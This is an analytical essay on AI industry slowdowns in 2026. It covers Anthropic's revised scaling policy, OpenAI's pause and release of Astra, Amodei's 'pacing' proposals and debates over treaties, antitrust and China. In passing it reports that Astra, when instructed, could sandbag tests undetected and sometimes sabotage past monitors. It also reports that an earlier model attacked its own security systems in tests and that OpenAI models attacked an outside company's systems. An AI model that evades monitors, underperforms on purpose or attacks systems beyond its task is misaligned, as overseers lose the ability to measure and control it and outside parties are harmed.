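This argument works only if Anthropic is more careful than whoever would take its place, and every leading company can believe that of itself. It is also a better argument for promising to pause if the other leading companies pause than for making no promise. Anthropic did keep a narrow promise. TIME reported that the company would still delay development if its leaders thought both that it was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. However, a company that wants to continue can easily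 doubt that it is ahead.

Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member who was glad that Anthropic would no longer be "tying [ourselves] to the mast". The metaphor better suits the case for binding commitments. Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast because he knew he would want the wrong thing once he heard the Sirens, and a company with investors and rivals has a similar reason to bind itself in advance.

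Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now relies on a roadmap of safety goals and on risk reports, and it provides for outside review. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz writes that the company has largely replaced hard commitments with arguments that it finds reasonable itself, though he thinks admitting this is better than quietly breaking a promise. The old promise was less firm than it looked, because Anthropic could rewrite the policy at any time. The list of changes in the July edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) shows that the company did so three times before the February version and four more times by July.

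### OpenAI's slowdown in August 2026

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. This is one level above "High", which its earlier models had reached. A model crosses the "Critical" threshold if it can find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that no leading company had previously committed to slowing one of its own models because of cybersecurity.

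On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave more details. The company had stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. In this training, a model attempts tasks many times and software rewards the successful attempts. OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold. The company cited the preliminary evidence about Astra and the Hugging Face incident, in which other OpenAI models had attacked an outside company's systems.

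OpenAI kept training of its frontier models paused after researchers made a series of observations, some of which showed varying degrees of misalignment, according to *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练*, an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said no single event had led to the decision. Mia Glaese, who works on safety and alignment at OpenAI, said the company was a long way from returning to normal.

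Ten days later OpenAI restarted the large run. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the model did meet the Critical threshold, and on 3 September the company released it as GPT-6 Astra. A limited set of organisations got access first, with paying customers to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

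In less than four weeks, OpenAI went from suspecting that Astra was dangerous to being sure of it, and still released it. The thresholds are designed to allow this when a developer has the required safeguards. Whether OpenAI was right to release Astra depends on how good those safeguards are, and the company's own evidence on that is mixed.

Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If each request had an independent 8.5% chance of working, someone who made ten would have a 59% chance of at least one success. An attacker would also have to get past separate filters and the monitoring of suspicious accounts. OpenAI also tested whether the models would attack the security systems around them instead of doing a very hard task. Sol tried this in 56% of the tests when its usual safeguards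 were off, and Astra never did. That is a large improvement, but by a rule of thumb for failure rates, even a hundred tests without an attempt would be compatible with a true rate of up to 3%.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when testers instructed Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and it sometimes got away with sabotage. The company has seen this behavior mainly when it told the model to do it. But capability thresholds depend on models doing their best in tests. If a later model did badly on purpose without instructions, a low score would no longer show that it was below a threshold, and its developer could rarely rule out danger.

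OpenAI reported that its caution caused "great cost and delays" to its research, and estimated that the new monitoring needs about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. The slowdown shows that a leading company can stop important training for two weeks without waiting for its rivals to agree, but it is much weaker evidence that one would stop for a year. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether OpenAI had solved its problems by 28 August or had merely become impatient, because the company wrote the standard and judged whether it had met it.

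### From a pause to pacing

The best-known call for AI companies to pause came in March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. In an open letter, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if they would not. No leading developer stopped, although thousands of people signed the letter, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, who had registered his own AI company, xAI, earlier that month.

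Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody would have known what to do with the time. Models then could not act coherently in the world or carry out significant deception or hacking. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models do show such problems, so researchers can learn from them, and he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He thinks r in the break-even condition was close to zero in 2023 and is now large.

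Amodei is right that researchers could not have studied misbehaving agents before there were any, but a pause has other uses. Biologists agreed on precautions during the recombinant DNA moratorium. Governments could have started tracking AI chips or training inspectors during a six-month pause in 2023, and both would be useful now. Amodei also had a stake in the question, since Anthropic released its first Claude model in the same month as the letter.

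In July 2026, 1,224 employees of AI companies warned in a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" that AI research might soon become so automated that nobody could understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately slowing that research, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement, and Pachocki and Amodei signed it.

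In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz quotes a count in which about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's signed the statement. Employees who did not sign did not necessarily disagree, since many may never have considered the matter. Signing also did not take much courage at Anthropic, where the chief executive had signed. The statement is good evidence that people at the top of at least two companies worry about automated research, but weaker evidence of what their staff as a whole think.

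Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) thought the statement's wording was much too soft. He wrote that experts disagree about whether AI's chance of destroying civilisation is 2–20% or above 90%, and that a bridge would close immediately if engineers had a similar disagreement about it. Mowshowitz shares much of his alarm but defends the statement, because people who disagree about whether to slow down now could still agree to prepare for a slowdown.

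By September Amodei wanted to go further, because AI was speeding up its own development and because a more capable group of agents as badly aligned as those in the Hugging Face incident could do catastrophic damage within six to twelve months. He proposed slowing the growth of AI's abilities without halting training, which he calls pacing. First, companies would give outside evaluators much the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common limits, and finally democracies would seek agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) points out that this commitment lets others watch Anthropic but doesn't slow it down.

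The company slowed down in November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei set out principles for a law on advanced AI, including audits and a limit on how fast AI may improve itself.

According to the same essay, Anthropic had already put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. It was also holding back the general release of new frontier models until it got better at detecting misuse, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Amodei said that no safety incident had prompted the pretraining delay and that Anthropic would extend it if it had not made enough progress by January.

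The speed limit is a waiting period. Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable, though it can use the model for safety work during that time. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days and to let a qualified agency extend it.

He compares this to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. The wait slows AI more when new models come faster. If each new model takes six months, a two-week wait adds at most 8% to that time. If AI could design and train its successor in two weeks, the same wait would halve the number of generations, from 26 a year to 13. A 90-day wait would limit AI to about four generations a year, however fast the training. The rule would therefore slow AI only a little now but a great deal during an intelligence explosion, provided companies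 could not avoid it by making many improvements too small to count.

### Plans for a longer delay

Others want a delay of years. In November 2025 researchers at MIRI published a draft treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would halt progress towards superintelligence until it could continue safely. Members would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations, roughly a twentieth of the usual estimate for GPT-4's training, and outlaw some kinds of research. People could keep using existing AI. Inspectors would check compliance mainly by tracking chips, and any group of more than 16 leading AI chips would have to be kept in a monitored facility. The researchers admitted that the political will for such a treaty did not exist.

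The AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which relies on international agreement to delay superintelligence until about 2040. The group proposes this delay while its forecasters now expect AI to be able to replace the best human researchers in 2027. A 14-year wait is longer than any in Bostrom's basic results, which count only people now alive, but shorter than the 22 years that someone might accept for the sake of later generations in the case with 5% progress a year.

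| Proposal | What it would restrict | Length of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, 2023 | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months |
| Draft treaty, 2025 | Large training runs and some research | Until development is safe |
| "Pacing the Frontier", 2026 | Nothing yet, but governments would prepare the tools | None |
| *AI 2040: Plan A* | Progress to superintelligence | Until about 2040 |
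| Amodei's proposed law, 2026 | Using a new model to improve its successors | 60 to 90 days per model, or longer |

### Self-interest and share offerings

Anthropic was preparing to go public when Amodei published his September essay. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but thinks it comes second to his commercial ambitions, since he was not worried enough to delay the offering. He adds that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, and that the proposals all benefit the company.

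The blogger Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, replies that Amodei was calling for safety regulation long before he had the power to shape it. The timing is also evidence against a simple marketing ploy, because Anthropic had already raised its money by selling shares on 19 November when Amodei announced the training delay on 30 November. But a company still cares about its share price after an offering, and Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement. If investors like restraint, a company sacrifices less by announcing it than it seems to.

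The delay could still hurt Anthropic's competitive position. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

Suspicion about a company's motives matters most when outsiders have to take its word. Embedded evaluators are meant to solve that problem, but Karpf doubts that they can. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, though those supervisors have government backing. Karpf argues that evaluators who earn a fraction of what the Anthropic staff beside them earn will eventually apply for jobs there. He cites the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which failed to expose fraud at its client Enron.

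METR's work at Anthropic supports both sides. A captured evaluator would be unlikely to publish an estimate of faster research that critics such as Mowshowitz could use against the company. But METR could not overrule Anthropic when the company kept most of the best evidence out of the public version. A law giving evaluators a right of access, as Amodei proposes, would answer part of Karpf's objection, and more of it if someone other than the companies chose and paid the evaluators.

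Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, is more worried about the regulator. He complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI without discussing how to align the officials who could switch it off, and that large companies with many lawyers would end up writing the rules. This is a reasonable fear about any regulator, but it is a less convincing reason to think the law would shut out small companies, because a rule about frontier models would apply to a company only once it could build one.

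### China and President Trump

Competition with China is the most common objection to slowing down, and Anthropic used to emphasize it. Anthropic's *2028 AI leadership* argues that democracies must stay ahead of authoritarian governments in AI. Amodei still believes this, which is one reason he calls a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

He says that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, but he would like an extra year or two for work on alignment. America would lose its lead if it alone slowed down by that much. His plan therefore needs either an agreement with China or a longer lead, which he hopes to get by restricting China's access to advanced chips. Those restrictions make an agreement harder to reach. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called his essay an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance,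 according to Alberto.

Verification is another difficulty. Amodei compares a speed limit on self-improving AI to the SALT agreements, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear missiles. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* objects that satellites can count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions. The nuclear test ban of 1963 did not cover underground tests, which were hard to detect from a distance. The draft treaty's limits on chips would be easier to verify than a limit on the speed of research, because inspectors can count chips, but the chip limits are also far more drastic.

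President Trump rejected the idea within days. He said that "whoever wins AI, wins" and that slowing down would help China, and on 14 September he called the fears behind the idea a "sick conspiracy", as Grech (2026) recounts in *Dario Is Right*. He also said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and intelligent president. His remark about winning assumes that whoever builds the most powerful AI will control it, which Amodei doubts.

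Trump also asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. The economist George Stigler had argued in 1971 that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it to their own benefit. If he was right, Trump's question is a good reason to be suspicious of the rules companies propose, but it has no bearing on whether the danger is real.

The White House later accepted part of Amodei's plan, agreeing to watch AI development more closely, which is much easier than agreeing to slow it. It arranged a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and its Accord on Super Intelligence advocated measures similar to embedded evaluators.

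### Antitrust law

American competition law forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce, and an agreement to hold back better models could look like that. Good intentions may not be a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that cheap work would be dangerous, but the court refused to accept that competition itself could be the problem. Amodei concedes that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging", and wants the government to grant an exemption so that companies can negotiate.

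The law restricts only private agreements. It did not stop OpenAI from pausing its training in August or Anthropic from delaying its next model, since each acted alone. It also would not prevent Congress from imposing the same limit on everyone. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* argues that no single laboratory should decide the pace of AI and that the choice should be democratic. Legislation would also protect a cautious company from losing business to a less cautious one, which an exemption alone would not do.

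### Whether pacing is enough

Häggström thinks all of this is far too little. He had compared Amodei's first essay to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. After the second essay, he wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) that he should have said 85 instead of 50. He calculates that if six more generations of Claude lead to an AI that nobody can stop, waiting 14 days after each one would delay that AI by 84 days. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require would delay it by 12 to 18 months, but Anthropic will not wait that long unless its competitors have to.

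There is a good argument behind the sarcasm. Suppose safety research removes half the remaining risk each year. Six weeks of research would then remove about 8% of the risk, and the next six weeks would remove about 8% of what is left. If the first delay is worthwhile, the second very nearly is too, so anyone who supports a six-week pause needs a reason for stopping there. A company pausing alone has one, because its rivals will catch up, but that reason would not apply if all the companies paused together.

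In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz asks whether Amodei would favour an indefinite pause if every country joined it. Amodei would still have his other reasons for not pausing, which are AI's benefits and his belief that people can build it safely. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible, but he does not say what evidence would persuade it. That promise is weaker than the one the company dropped in February, which at least specified a condition.

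Some critics want careful companies to stop even if no one else does. Scott Alexander calls this view SURA, for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", and opposes it, although he supports a global pause. Mowshowitz summarises Alexander's case in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, writing that a global pause will probably not happen and that, without one, our chances depend on having people who care about alignment inside the companies that carry on. Mowshowitz disagrees, partly because he thinks people who resign and raise the alarm do change minds. Häggström holds that anyone on course to destroy the world must unconditionally take any chance to delay it.

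The dispute depends on how much safer a careful company makes the race and how likely its departure is to set off a worldwide pause. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the risk of catastrophe is 15% if the company stays, 20% if it leaves and no pause follows, and 5% if its departure sets off a pause. Leaving then reduces the risk only if the chance of a pause is more than one in three. If the company makes the race only slightly safer, so that the risk without it is 16% rather than 20%, the chance only has to be more than one in eleven. Amodei himself admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field. If the race would be slow enough without Anthropic, leaving could reduce the risk even if no other company followed.
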